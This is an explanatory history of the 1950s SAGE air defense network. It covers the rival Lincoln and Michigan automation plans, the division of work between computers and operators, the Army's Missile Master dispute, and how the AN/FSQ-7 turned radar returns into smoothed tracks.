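# SAGE air defense and the idea of the semi-automatic human-machine system

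## What SAGE was and what "semi-automatic" meant

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a computerized air defense network that the United States Air Force built in the 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to large concrete blockhouses. In each blockhouse, a computer tracked the aircraft overhead, while officers and airmen at consoles identified them and sent fighters or missiles against the hostile ones. The first blockhouse went into service in New Jersey in 1958, and the last six closed in 1983. "Ground environment" was the Air Force's term for the radars, communications and control rooms that an interceptor pilot relied on. "Semi-automatic" meant that the computer did part of a continuing task and people used the computer to do the rest.

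### The bomber threat and the manual system

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, about three years sooner than American intelligence had expected. It also had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lincoln Laboratory to work on the problem, and the laboratory's history describes a public mood of fear and helplessness, with civil defense groups building shelters. In the autumn of 1949, George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, arranged to visit a radar station. He found equipment left over from World War II, operators with very little instruction in air defense, and radios that a nuclear explosion would disrupt.

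After the Korean War began in June 1950, Congress released money for a better system. By May 1952 the Air Defense Command (ADC), the branch of the Air Force responsible for the continental United States, had equipped 75 permanent radar stations. The radars were newer, but the method was the one Britain had used against German bombers in 1940. An operator watched a radar screen for a spot of light and read its position over the telephone to a plotter, who marked it on a large board. As the marks accumulated, others in the room worked out the aircraft's direction and speed and tried to match it with a known flight. If they found no match, a controller chose a fighter, judged from the board which way it should fly, and radioed the heading to the pilot.

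Every step took time, so the board showed where aircraft had been some minutes earlier, and at every handover someone could mishear a number or mark it in the wrong place. The delay mattered more against jets, which flew at around 600 miles an hour, than against propeller bombers. According to ADC's later history of its own work, 210,000 civilian volunteers took part in an exercise in June 1951, watching the sky for aircraft that radar missed. A sighting took 8.1 minutes on average to travel from the observation post to the people controlling the interceptors, and in that time a jet would have covered about 80 miles. The sighting spent 3.4 of those minutes inside the "filter center", where staff received the reports and passed them on. These times are for reports from people with binoculars and telephones, so they are not a fair measure of the radar stations, but the radar plots also traveled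 by voice.

According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, an official ADC history, some critics in late 1950 expected such a defense to stop only 5 to 30 percent of an attacking force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told Congress in 1953 that any defense stopping 25 percent was highly capable, and he preferred to spend scarce money on American bombers. About 30 scientists who met at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1952 thought that 60 to 70 percent was achievable.

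### Four tasks, and the machine that shared them

Air defense of this kind consists of four tasks. Tracking means joining successive radar returns into a record, called a track, of one aircraft's position, speed and heading. Identification means deciding whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. Weapons assignment means choosing which interceptor or missile to send against which track. Guidance means calculating and sending the headings that bring the interceptor to its target.

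In the manual system, people did all four tasks. In SAGE, broadly, the computer took over most of the tracking and the arithmetic of guidance, while officers kept identification and weapons assignment. This is a simplification. In a 1953 memorandum quoted by Lincoln Laboratory, Valley and Jay Forrester, the head of MIT's computer project, wrote that the proposed system's computers would detect and track aircraft, assemble the tracks into a complete picture of the air, and guide weapons. Their summary does not mention identification or weapons assignment by name. The Laboratory's present-day outline of SAGE says that the direction center assigned the interceptors, but a direction center was a building that held both a computer and more than a hundred operator stations, so it is unclear from this whether the computer or the operators made the assignments.

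Each direction center ran the defense of one area, called a sector. The typical building had four stories, and the computer filled one floor. It received data from many radars and sent guidance to interceptors and missile sites. It also exchanged tracks with neighboring centers, so that they did not have to find an aircraft again when it crossed a boundary. Combat centers each supervised several sectors and allocated weapons among them. A combat center had its own computer, the AN/FSQ-8, which handled no radar data and communicated only with the direction centers and higher headquarters.

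The direction center's computer was the AN/FSQ-7, which IBM built to a design it had developed with Lincoln Laboratory. It weighed 250 tons, contained 49,000 vacuum tubes and had a 3,000-kilowatt power supply. Vacuum tubes fail often, so IBM installed the machine as an identical pair, with one computer running the sector and the other on standby. The second computer nearly doubled the planners' price, which McMullen gives as $6.3 million for a single computer and $11.8 million for a pair. It also made the system more reliable, and Lincoln Laboratory reports that both computers in a pair were down at the same time for an average of 3.77 hours a year.

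### From Project Charles to the first sectors

Valley's visit led to a committee of scientists, which began meeting weekly in January 1950. Its members reasoned that a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude and drop below the radar horizon for only the last tenth or so of its journey, using little extra fuel. The existing radars stood so far apart that a low-flying bomber could find a clear path between them to almost any city. The remedy was many radars placed close together. But these would produce more reports than any room of plotters could handle, so the committee wanted a computer that could process the reports as they arrived.

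No such computer was for sale. When Valley telephoned several manufacturers, they took him for a crackpot. Forrester's group at MIT was already building a suitable machine, called Whirlwind, for a flight simulator, and was about to lose its sponsor. In September 1950 a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston, sent its signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, and a passing aircraft showed up on the computer's screen.

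MIT's president was reluctant to open another military laboratory and asked for a study first. The study, Project Charles, ran from February to August 1951 and involved 28 scientists and engineers, 11 of them from MIT. They endorsed Valley's plan for a centralized system built around a digital computer, although their director, Wheeler Loomis, warned the Air Force not to expect any spectacular new technique to solve the problem overnight. MIT then set up Lincoln Laboratory under an Air Force contract. By September 1953 its engineers had a small working version in eastern Massachusetts, the Cape Cod System, with Whirlwind at its center. It could follow 48 aircraft and control ten interceptions at once.

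By then the Air Force had committed itself, having dropped a less centralized proposal from the University of Michigan in May. In October 1953, some weeks after news that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, the National Security Council adopted automated data handling as part of an air defense program that it priced at $20 billion over five years. The project had begun in 1951 as Project Lincoln and was now called the Lincoln Transition System. It was renamed SAGE in the late summer of 1954.

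In early 1954, planners hoped to have the first sector running by January 1957, but they missed that date by a year and a half. Part of the reason was the master computer program. In June 1956, Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the program was nearly a year behind because there were too few programmers and too little time available on the one prototype computer. The Air Force declared the New York Sector, which it ran from McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, operational on June 26, 1958. (Lincoln Laboratory gives July 1 as the date for the computer there.) The Boston Sector followed in September, and the Syracuse Sector and the first combat center on January 1, 1959.

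Most accounts date the end of construction to 1962 or 1963. MITRE, the nonprofit company that took over the engineering from Lincoln Laboratory in 1958, gives both years in its short chronology, *The SAGE Story*.

### How many centers, and at what cost

The network shrank on paper several times before the Air Force stopped building it.

| Stage | Direction centers | Combat centers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
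| Plan of January 1954 | 46 | none separate | McMullen |
| Schedule of October 1954 | 40 | 9 | McMullen |
| Plan of March 1955 | 32 | 8 | McMullen |
| Program at the end of 1958 | 29 | 7 | McMullen |
| Built | 24 | 3 | Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE |
| Built | 22 | 3 | Volmar |

Some of the early reductions were possible because the engineers found that one computer could handle data from more radars than they had expected, so each center could cover a larger area. The later reductions were driven by concerns about cost and missiles.

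The disagreement over the final count may come from confusing centers with computers. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2019), a Harvard dissertation on air defense and nuclear command, counts 22 centers, including one in Canada and three with an attached combat center. Lincoln Laboratory gives 24 as both the number of centers and the number of AN/FSQ-7 computers that IBM manufactured. At least one of those computers never ran a sector and went instead to Santa Monica, California, for the programmers. That would explain half of the gap.

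The cost is much harder to settle, because any total depends on what is counted. In January 1954 ADC expected to pay $1.128 billion for all 46 direction centers. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965* puts ADC's November 1958 estimate for a smaller system at $2.195 billion through fiscal year 1964. Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the whole project and puts SAGE's running cost in 1962 at $2 billion a year. That annual figure is hard to reconcile with ADC's estimate unless it includes a good part of the surrounding air defense program, such as the radars, interceptors and missiles. Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE both write that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, but neither gives a figure.

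In 1956 members of the House Appropriations Committee learned that leasing telephone lines for the full SAGE network might cost $200 million a year or more, and they ordered an investigation. Federal regulators later approved a bulk rate, and the estimate fell to about $148 million.

### Missiles overtake the system

On October 4, 1957, nine months before the New York Sector opened, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could probably soon land a warhead on another continent. SAGE's radars could not detect an intercontinental missile, so its operators could not direct weapons against one. The blockhouses were also conspicuous and easy targets, and McMullen judges that a handful of missiles could have crippled the defense against bombers as well.

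ADC responded in November 1958 by proposing ten underground "super combat centers", nine in the United States and one in Canada, with transistorized computers in place of vacuum tubes. Each would have been able to take over the work of the direction centers subordinate to it if missiles destroyed them. Air Force headquarters began cutting lower-priority direction centers from the program to pay for the bunkers, but on March 30, 1960, it cancelled the bunkers too, for lack of money. Excavation had begun at only one site, North Bay, Ontario, where the Air Force installed an ordinary AN/FSQ-7.

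By the time North Bay opened in 1963, five other centers had shut, none after more than four years of use. The direction center at Minot, North Dakota, lasted barely two years, and the building beside it, meant for a combat center, never received its equipment. The Soviet Union had put its money into missiles and had never built the large bomber fleet that American planners feared. By Volmar's account, SAGE was made up of soft targets and was expected to have few aircraft to intercept.

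Some bombers remained, however, and someone had to direct the fighters if the blockhouses were destroyed. In March 1961, less than three years after the first SAGE sector opened, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to keep the older manual method as a backup, so that crews at radar stations away from likely targets could control interceptors. The radar stations received small transistorized computers later in the decade. Further rounds of closures in the late 1960s left six SAGE centers, which operated until 1983.

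### What the evidence has to settle

SAGE has a reputation as the origin of interactive computing and the model for later systems in which people supervise machines. Whether it deserves that reputation depends partly on how work was divided between the computer and its operators. If the computer made the important decisions and the operators confirmed them, or if the operators spent their shifts correcting the computer, then "semi-automatic" means something quite different from a partnership.

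No Soviet raid ever tested SAGE, and people who have studied the evidence disagree sharply about whether it would have worked. Lincoln Laboratory regards its prototype as a great success. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, wrote that SAGE would have failed in war and that enemy jamming could easily have blinded it.

Volmar points out that the favorable accounts of SAGE have tended to come from the engineers and scientists who staked their careers on building it. They were well placed to know how later designers used their ideas, but they also had good reason to remember those ideas as influential.

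## Archival records: the choice between two degrees of automation, 1951 to 1956

Declassified Air Force files preserve the arguments of people who wanted an alternative to SAGE. In the early 1950s the Air Force had two plans for automating air defense. Under Lincoln Laboratory's plan, digital computers would track aircraft, and control of the battle would move to a few large centers. The University of Michigan proposed to leave tracking to people, give them machines that stored and relayed the tracks, and keep control at the radar stations. Air Defense Command, which would have to operate whichever system the Air Force bought, preferred Michigan's plan.

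### Project Charles and the British display system

When Project Charles endorsed the digital computer in 1951, its members reasoned that a control center, the headquarters above several radar stations, mostly correlated simple information and used it to make routine decisions. They preferred a digital machine because it could take a new set of orders on paper tape, whereas an analogue machine's functions were largely fixed when it was built. Volmar notes that they said nothing else about programming. According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, they predicted that an automated system covering roughly one air division, ADC's regional command, could be in place by the end of 1956. Volmar gives their date as the end of 1955.

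The Air Force was already considering a less automatic device, the Comprehensive Display System (CDS), which the Royal Navy had developed. An operator picked out an aircraft's echo on a radar screen with a trackball or joystick, and the machine stored its coordinates as a pair of voltages. Circuits then moved the stored position along with the echo. If the aircraft turned too sharply, or its echo became confused with others, the operator had to enter it again. Switches recorded its altitude, the number of planes and the weapon assigned to it. The machine could store 96 tracks, and experiments suggested that one person could manage about ten.

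Project Charles rejected CDS. Most of its techniques were six or seven years old, and it served only a single radar or a closely associated group, so it could not link stations across a wide area.

### How the Michigan plan would have worked

Engineers at Michigan's Willow Run Research Center set out to remove that second objection. Their proposal of September 1952, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), kept the human trackers of CDS but stored the tracks digitally, so that machines could pass them from place to place. Tubes of heated mercury held the data as sound waves, which a circuit had to read, amplify and write back before they faded.

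In this plan a direction center was still the control room of a radar station. It would have had one store for 100 local tracks entered by its own operators and another for 60 remote tracks from elsewhere. Each track took up 82 bits, and operators could add an identification and a weapons assignment by hand. The links were supposed to carry 60 tracks a second, so a direction center could send its 100 local tracks to the control center in 1.67 seconds. The control center would collect tracks from eight direction centers in turn, taking 13.4 seconds, and store up to 500 on a magnetic drum. Since a typical search radar turned once every 15 seconds, every site in the division would have had the same picture within one turn.

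The links were a weak point. Sixty tracks of 82 bits each come to nearly 5,000 bits a second, and experimenters were then sending digital data over telephone circuits at around 500. Michigan's engineers planned to use microwave relays, which had ample bandwidth, but they did not explain how the sending and receiving equipment would reach that speed.

They left out the digital computer because they judged it too expensive and unreliable for a system that had to be ready by 1955. Analogue circuits would do the calculating, and the Air Force could replace them later.

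### The case for each plan

ADC's main reason for preferring ADIS was time. In October 1952 its commander, General Benjamin Chidlaw, advised Air Force headquarters that the highly automated system was too far in the future. He wanted it designed for defense against ballistic missiles, and he wanted ADIS for use against bombers in 1955. ADIS also fitted ADC's plans to redraw its air divisions, which assumed that a direction center could handle 100 tracks and a control center 500, the capacities Michigan offered. ADIS would also replace the passing of plots by voice, which experience had shown to be the worst source of errors and delay. Volmar finds that the Michigan engineers knew ADC's doctrine and operations fairly well. ADC headquarters had little information about Lincoln's project.

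Forrester (1952) wrote the reply within about two weeks, for an Air Force colonel to use at the Pentagon. Much of it concerned the schedule. He argued that the core of ADIS did not exist in any form and that going into production without a prototype would mean years of repairs at remote stations. He expected the first dozen direction centers to be useful in 1958.

He also doubted that people could operate it. The identification officer would have three radar screens, a tube for reading codes, and at least 18 knobs and switches. Forrester quoted the minutes of a conference held by the plan's own backers, which described simulated raids of up to 250 planes. In these raids, the officer assigning weapons was overwhelmed even when he had few decisions to make, and a simple rule could work as well as human ingenuity. Forrester took this to mean that a man could do the job if it were made simple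 enough for a machine to do. He thought tests with 100 tracks would very probably show that the crew could not cope. At ten tracks per operator, a full store needed only about ten trackers, so the harder problem was probably the officers' workload.

Forrester attached a comparison of the two systems:

| | ADIS | Lincoln's system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a track | Manual | Automatic, manual or a mixture |
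| Tracking | Manual, with machine assistance | Automatic |
| Weapons assignment | Manual | Automatic, with manual override |
| Track capacity | 100 | 500 |
| New operating and maintenance staff per division | 1,230 | 250 |
| Training needed to regain present efficiency | One year | One month |
| First production model | 1955, then modifications | 1956 |

These are one competitor's estimates of both systems, and the track capacities are not directly comparable. The 100 tracks are for a single ADIS direction center, and the control center above it would have stored 500. The skeptics were right about Lincoln's dates. Michigan and ADC expected a system of the kind Project Charles described to arrive between 1958 and 1960, and the first SAGE sector opened in June 1958. Nobody can check Forrester's forecast for ADIS because the Air Force never built the system.

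The plans also differed in how much they centralized control. McMullen counts roughly 25 direction centers under ADIS, each running its own part of the battle, compared with fewer than ten control centers under Lincoln's plan. Neither number was settled. The Michigan production schedule that Forrester reproduced went up to 100 direction centers, and by December 1953 ADC's planners wanted 46 computerized centers for the Lincoln system.

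### The decision of May 1953

In January 1953 MIT's president, James Killian, wrote to the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, threatening to withdraw from the air defense project. He had made a similar threat over money in December 1951. This time he proposed an outside review to settle the matter between the two universities, and Finletter agreed within days. General Earle Partridge, who headed the Air Force's research command, told both universities that he would support both plans until one proved itself or the budget forced a choice. That month, according to the MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953), Lincoln decided to demonstrate its system to the Air Force by September.

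Meanwhile, Michigan was having trouble finding a manufacturer. Western Electric, the company best suited to the work, returned the specifications without comment. Hughes and Bendix declined to bid, and the only really promising offer, from General Electric, arrived late.

On May 6, Partridge told Chidlaw that the Air Force had chosen Lincoln's system, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". He did not wait for the September demonstration or for the outside review, which Bell Telephone Laboratories finished in December and which was not entirely favorable to MIT. He could not have tested the two systems side by side, because neither was complete.

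Volmar went through the surviving correspondence and could not trace the choice to a single cause. Other historians have suggested that Lincoln won over the Air Force's middle ranks, that IBM refused to deal with its competitor, or that Michigan did not think the fight was worth having. Volmar thinks each may have played a part, but gives the most weight to MIT's standing in the Pentagon. Finletter's office accumulated nearly 200 pages on MIT and fewer than a dozen on Michigan, although the two projects were expected to cost about the same in the coming fiscal year. The formal statement of need, which should have come before any purchase, was not approved until February 1955. Some of the relevant records are still classified or no longer exist, and the people involved may have settled the matter in conversation. The files are good evidence of what each party wanted and when the choice was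 made, but they do not contain Partridge's reasons.

### What Lincoln proposed to leave to people

In December 1952, Forrester, George Valley and four colleagues drafted a proposal as Lincoln's full answer to Michigan. They presented the computer as an assistant to the existing crew. Officers would still identify aircraft, with the computer's help in comparing tracks with flight plans. They would also still designate targets, and the computer would recommend a weapon. The computer would then calculate the interceptor's course and could send it straight to the autopilot, while a controller watched and stepped in if something looked wrong.

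The general rule was that machines should do simple, routine work such as comparing and correlating. People were to recognize complex patterns and handle tasks too rare to be worth mechanizing. The commander would monitor and approve any machine decision that affected the safety of men and aircraft.

This is a weaker form of automation than the one in Forrester's table of two months earlier, where weapons assignment was automatic "with manual override". With an override, the computer's choice takes effect unless an officer intervenes, whereas here it takes effect only if an officer approves it. In a raid with hundreds of tracks, this could make the officer's job very different.

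By January 1954 the wording had moved further toward the officers. Bell's reviewers had called the system a complete break with existing practice. Lincoln Laboratory's *Comments on BTL Report #3 to ARDC* (1954) answered that only small departures were necessary. The laboratory's staff listed deciding on identification, evaluating threats and assigning weapons under "command", separate from data processing. They wrote that the "Thinking" and "Decision" jobs would remain the same, while many other tasks would become simpler, as work does when a model shop becomes an assembly line. Fourteen months later, ADC's vice commander introduced the operational plan for SAGE as a "complete departure" from many older concepts.

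The difference in audience probably explains some of this. Forrester's table was meant to beat a less automatic rival, while the later papers had to reassure an Air Force worried about its doctrine and its jobs. So the wording may have changed more than the engineering did. All of these papers are statements of intention written years before the first SAGE direction center opened, so they cannot show how its officers and airmen actually divided the work with the computer.

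### Human labor as slack

Volmar argues that the engineers on both sides overlooked what he calls slack, which people had been contributing all along. When too many aircraft appeared at once, a scope reader could decline to report one that seemed unimportant, and staff could filter what they passed up to their superiors. The RAND Corporation's experiments with air defense crews had shown how much these adjustments mattered. If a designer replaces the scope reader with a device that performs only the written part of the job, the crew loses this ability to adjust.

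ADIS would have kept more people, and so perhaps more slack, but the proposal contained no rule for dividing work between people and machines. Volmar suspects that its large crews were a concession to the 1955 deadline, since the Michigan engineers hardly mentioned human judgment as an advantage. Lincoln had such a rule, but its engineers expected the machine to make plotters, tellers and scope readers unnecessary. For example, Bell's reviewers objected that masking parts of the radar picture depended, perhaps dangerously, on one operator's uncontrolled judgment. Lincoln replied that a supervisor guided these operators, that human trackers would be far more dangerous, and that it was already experimenting with mechanizing the job.

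Some of the labor that automation saved came back as programming work. Under the 1952 proposal, a staff of five to twenty people would keep the computer programs up to date for the whole network. In practice, according to Volmar, each site needed about that many, and the main programming contractor employed several hundred more.

Volmar argues that engineers and some officers overestimated unproven electronic remedies and underestimated how well people compensated for trouble. He does not claim that the manual system was good enough. His argument seems a fair reading of the two proposals. How much slack survived in SAGE itself is a separate question, because operators can find ways to adjust that no designer planned.

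### The Army's objection and Missile Master

Central control depended on communications. Bell's reviewers had favored tracking at the radar sites partly because a station could then keep working if it were cut off. Lincoln's staff answered that standby communications would be cheaper and more practical than standby operations rooms. The Army raised the problem again in December 1955, when the new joint headquarters, Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD), tried to write a plan for SAGE to control the Army's Nike antiaircraft missiles.

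Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's antiaircraft forces, objected to SAGE assigning targets to individual batteries. He considered SAGE "dangerously sensitive" to enemy jamming of its radars and disruption of its communications, and wrote that in either case the batteries would have no adequate way to divide the targets among themselves. Nike missiles had a very short flight time and could switch to a new target almost at once, and he thought central control would waste that advantage. He was happy to receive early warning and target information from the Air Force, but argued that "detailed control will most certainly degrade" the weapons.

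CONAD's commander, Partridge, the general who had ended the Michigan project, replied that the country might never have enough firepower to stop every bomber, so it had to avoid wasting weapons in battle or money on duplicate equipment. Two control systems would mean two air defenses. Friendly fire was also an older worry. An interceptor chasing a bomber could fly into airspace that the Army defended, and Air Force crews believed that antiaircraft gunners shot at anything in the air and identified it later, on the ground.

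Both generals had institutional reasons for their positions. Mickelsen was defending both his authority over his own weapons and Missile Master, a computerized center the Army was developing to distribute targets among Nike batteries. Partridge wanted Missile Master cancelled. The Army argued that equipment designed around its own operations would serve it best, which Volmar points out was similar to ADC's argument for ADIS a few years before. In May 1956 the Air Force's director of operations told the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, that operators could override the computer's decisions, so an Army crew inside a SAGE direction center would be as free to act as in its own building. This argument did not answer Mickelsen's point about broken communications, since an officer in the direction center would also lose contact with the batteries.

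In June 1956 Wilson decided that SAGE would control all air defense weapons. The Army would keep Missile Master, and SAGE would send its commands to the batteries through that system. In normal operation the Army commander could review SAGE's firing instructions before the batteries carried them out. If SAGE failed, or entered either of two partly degraded states, Missile Master would direct the missiles itself. McMullen calls the decision "Solomon-like". It gave Partridge the authority he wanted, while the fallback arrangement met much of Mickelsen's practical objection. Only trials could establish whether jamming would have blinded SAGE.

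The SAGE and Missile Master computers had not been designed to work together. SAGE equipment exchanged data at 1,300 bits a second and Missile Master at 750, so engineers had to add a converter and agree on a common set of messages. Volmar blames the Air Force for planning to control Nike without consulting the Army, although the services' engineers had some early contact. MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly* (1953) records that developers of an Army system visited on January 28, 1953, to discuss Lincoln's proposal and possible coordination. Joint tests of SAGE and Missile Master had only just begun at the end of 1959.

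## Design documents: how the computer turned radar returns into tracks

Automatic tracking was the main technical difference between Lincoln Laboratory's plan and Michigan's. By January 1957 Lincoln's engineers had turned it into 13 programs. *Automatic Tracking System Transfer Function* (Bleier and Vassalotti, 1957) describes these programs and the equations. The memorandum was written about 18 months before the first sector became operational, so the programmers may have changed some of the numbers in between. According to the memorandum, the computer could follow an aircraft by itself in good conditions, but people took over much of the work when conditions were poor.

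### At the radar site

A search radar sends out short pulses as its antenna turns, and the delay before an echo returns gives the distance to whatever reflected it. In the manual system, an operator judged whether a spot on the screen was an aircraft. In SAGE, a machine called the AN/FST-2 did this at each major radar site. Burroughs built it as two identical units with about 6,900 vacuum tubes in total. Four of the company's engineers explained how it worked in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1958).

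A single radar signal could come from an aircraft, but also from receiver noise, waves or clouds. Because a radar beam has some width, several pulses in a row strike the same aircraft as the antenna sweeps past, while random noise seldom repeats at the same distance. The AN/FST-2 stored the echoes from a fixed number of recent pulses on a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that held data on its surface. At each distance, it counted how many of those pulses had produced an echo. It registered the leading edge of a target when the count reached a threshold, and the trailing edge when the count fell to a second, usually lower threshold. Technicians could change the first threshold by swapping a plug-in circuit. A lower setting would have detected aircraft with weaker echoes but let through more false targets.

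The aircraft's bearing lay halfway between the two edges. In the engineers' example, the edges came at 100 and 120 units of antenna rotation, so the bearing was 110. The antenna kept turning while the report waited for the telephone line, so the machine counted how far the antenna had moved past the target. If the antenna had reached 200 by the time the line was free, the count was 90, and the machine subtracted 90 from 200 to recover 110.

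The finished message contained the target's distance, bearing and apparent width, and the time the report had spent waiting. It traveled over a telephone line at 1,300 bits a second, which could carry up to 50 targets a second. In heavy traffic a report could wait several seconds. The AN/FST-2 erased reports that waited past a set limit, on the assumption that the radar would detect the aircraft again on its next turn. An overloaded site could therefore lose reports before they reached the direction center's computer or its operators.

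Some aircraft carried a Mark X transponder, a radio that replied to radar signals. These replies were usually stronger than plain echoes, and the AN/FST-2 marked them so that the computer could give them priority.

Measuring a target's height required a second radar and a human operator. The direction center's computer sent the target's coordinates back to the radar site, where the AN/FST-2 pointed a height-finding antenna toward the aircraft. An operator there turned a wheel until a line on the screen lay across the target, then pressed a button to send back the reading.

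### One computer and a 15-second cycle

At the direction center, receiving equipment assembled each message and wrote it into an empty slot on another drum, along with its arrival time. Reports could come in at any moment, and the computer collected them in batches.

*Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Benington that the centers handed out to visitors, gives the main figures for the AN/FSQ-7. The computer's air defense program had 75,000 instructions, and the computer performed about 75,000 operations a second. Its core memory, the fast memory it calculated from, held 8,192 words. Each instruction took up one word, so only about a ninth of the program would have fitted in core memory, even without any data.

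The rest stayed on twelve drums with room for about 150,000 words. A short control program remained in core memory and loaded one routine at a time, with the data it needed. When the routine finished, the control program wrote the changed data back to the drum and loaded the next routine. Searching the drums, waiting for them to turn and moving data took up more than half the time, so the designers let the computer keep calculating during transfers, pausing six microseconds for each word. The Air Force kept the division into separate routines. The SAGE Programming Agency (1971) still described the software as a collection of subprograms, grouped into areas such as air surveillance and weapons direction.

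Every routine ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds, on a schedule set by a clock. When traffic was light, the control program waited for the next step's scheduled time instead of starting the cycle early. Everett and colleagues write that this simplified much of the control and input-output work without slowing the system's response.

The computer did its tracking in 15-second "frames," each about one rotation of a search radar and divided into three five-second "subframes." In every subframe it read the operators' switches, compared new radar returns with existing tracks, updated the tracks that were flying straight, and revised its records and displays. It did slower jobs once a frame, including sorting tracks by location and handling tracks that were turning. It added to a five-minute history of each track once a minute.

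### The second computer

While the active computer ran the sector, engineers usually used the standby for maintenance. It still had to be ready to take over, because a sector without a working computer had no air defense.

Vance, Dooley and Diss, whose paper is also in the Institute of Radio Engineers volume, were mainly concerned with how to switch computers without losing the picture of the air. That picture included decisions that operators would have had to make again after a fresh start. The active computer therefore copied a summary to the standby at intervals of a few seconds to a few minutes.

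When certain errors occurred in the active computer, the standby automatically cleared away its maintenance work and checked its copy of the air defense program. It added up the numbers on each section of drum, compared the sum with a stored total, and reloaded the section from tape if the two differed. A person then operated the switch that transferred the telephone lines and consoles to the standby. After the switch, the standby moved every track forward along its last known course to make up for the lost time.

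In a planned changeover, the active computer could pass on nearly everything. After a breakdown, only the summary was left, and the computer taking over had to collect incoming reports and rebuild the displays. Everett and colleagues claim that operators would hardly notice a changeover and that the equipment's part of it would take a few seconds. Vance, Dooley and Diss are more cautious and call the loss of data minor only if the interruption is short. Neither paper reports a measured recovery time for a working sector.

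### Matching a return to a track

Each radar reported distance and bearing from its own position, so the computer had to put all the returns on one map. If a radar is at (x₀, y₀) and reports an aircraft at distance R and bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, the aircraft is at x₀ + R sin θ and y₀ + R cos θ. The AN/FSQ-7 stored the two coordinates in the two halves of a single word and operated on both at once, which roughly doubled its speed for these calculations.

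One of the two errors remaining in the map position arose because radar measures the straight-line distance to an aircraft, which is longer than the distance along the ground. For an aircraft at 40,000 feet and 20 nautical miles away on the map, the difference is about one mile. To correct for this, the program first assumed a height based on a fixed antenna angle for each radar. If the return lay within six miles of a known track, the program could correct the position again using that track's altitude.

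The other error came from delay. A return was about two and a half seconds old by the time the program compared it with the tracks, and a 500-knot aircraft would have flown another 0.35 miles. The program moved the return forward along the track's course whenever this error exceeded an eighth of a mile.

The computer then had to decide which aircraft the return belonged to. It had already predicted a position for each track, and it drew two circles around that point, with radii of one and five miles. A return inside the small circle was consistent with an aircraft flying straight. The large circle allowed for a reasonable turn, even if the radars missed the aircraft for one frame. The program sorted the tracks into geographical boxes beforehand so that it did not have to compare every return with every track.

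An earlier memorandum, *The Application of Statistical Filter Design to a Particular Problem* (1953), had discussed where to center such a search. If the program accepted only returns very close to the prediction, the center had to be the aircraft's most probable position, but a wider search could justify a different center. The 1957 program used the same center for both circles.

### A worked example of smoothing

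A matching return was only a measurement, with errors of its own. If the computer had moved the track to each new return, the estimated speed and heading would have jumped about. If it had ignored small differences, it would have missed real changes. The usual compromise is to correct the estimate by a fraction of the difference. With position x, speed v and interval T, the method has three steps:

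- Predict the next position as x + vT.
- Measure the residual r, the distance from the predicted position to the return.
- Add αr to the predicted position and βr/T to the speed, where α and β are fractions that the designer chooses.

Bleier and Vassalotti describe how SAGE updated a track. For returns inside the small circle, the program added 5/16 of the residual to the position and 1/16 of it to the speed, which was measured in miles per 15-second frame. When several radars had reported the same aircraft, the program used the average residual.

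For example, an aircraft tracked heading east at 500 knots should cover 0.69 nautical miles in a five-second subframe. If a return appears 0.92 miles beyond the predicted position, just inside the small circle, the program moves the track forward from the prediction by 5/16 of that distance, or 0.29 miles. It also raises the speed by 1/16 of the distance, or 0.0575 miles per frame. At 240 frames an hour, this is about 14 knots. The new speed is 514 knots, and the next prediction is 0.71 miles beyond the corrected position.

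SAGE's settings were cautious. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and one correction every 15 seconds, none of them taken from SAGE, the same residual of 0.92 miles would move the position by 0.46 miles and raise the speed by about 66 knots. Such a track would follow a real acceleration sooner, but if the residual came from radar error, its speed would be wrong by about 66 knots. SAGE's program could make its smaller correction up to three times in the same 15 seconds, so its corrections for a real change would still add up.

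### Turns, crossings, clutter and missed returns

When an aircraft turned, its returns drifted out of the small circle. The program waited until the end of the frame to gather more evidence, then used returns in the large circle only if they were close enough together. For a track with a good record, it also required the return to lie within a rectangle around the prediction. At 500 knots, the equations give a rectangle that extends about three miles to either side but only about two ahead or behind, because an aircraft is more likely to change direction than speed.

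The corrections were based on the same reasoning. Along the direction of flight, the fractions stayed at 5/16 for position and 1/16 for speed, but sideways they rose to 9/16 and 1/4. If the 500-knot aircraft appeared two miles left of its predicted position, the program would move the track 1.1 miles left and give it a leftward speed of 120 knots, turning the estimated heading by about 13 degrees. The fractions for straight flight would have turned it by only 3 degrees.

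The program could therefore take several corrections to register a sharp turn fully. According to Snyder, engineers at the University of Illinois tested their own tracking programs on simulated "fishhook" turns at 450 miles an hour, some at four times the force of gravity. In a turn that sharp, an aircraft nearly reverses course in 15 seconds, the interval at which SAGE's program checked for turns.

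Crossing paths caused a different problem, because an ordinary radar echo carries no identity. When two tracks came within ten miles of each other, their large circles overlapped, and a return could belong to either. The program flagged these cases to help with the matching. If an aircraft had a transponder, the program could restrict its track to transponder replies, and it kept a score intended to stop other tracks from picking up those replies. If neither aircraft had a transponder, the program had less information for telling them apart. A shallow crossing would have been harder to resolve than a head-on one, since the aircraft would have stayed close together for many cycles.

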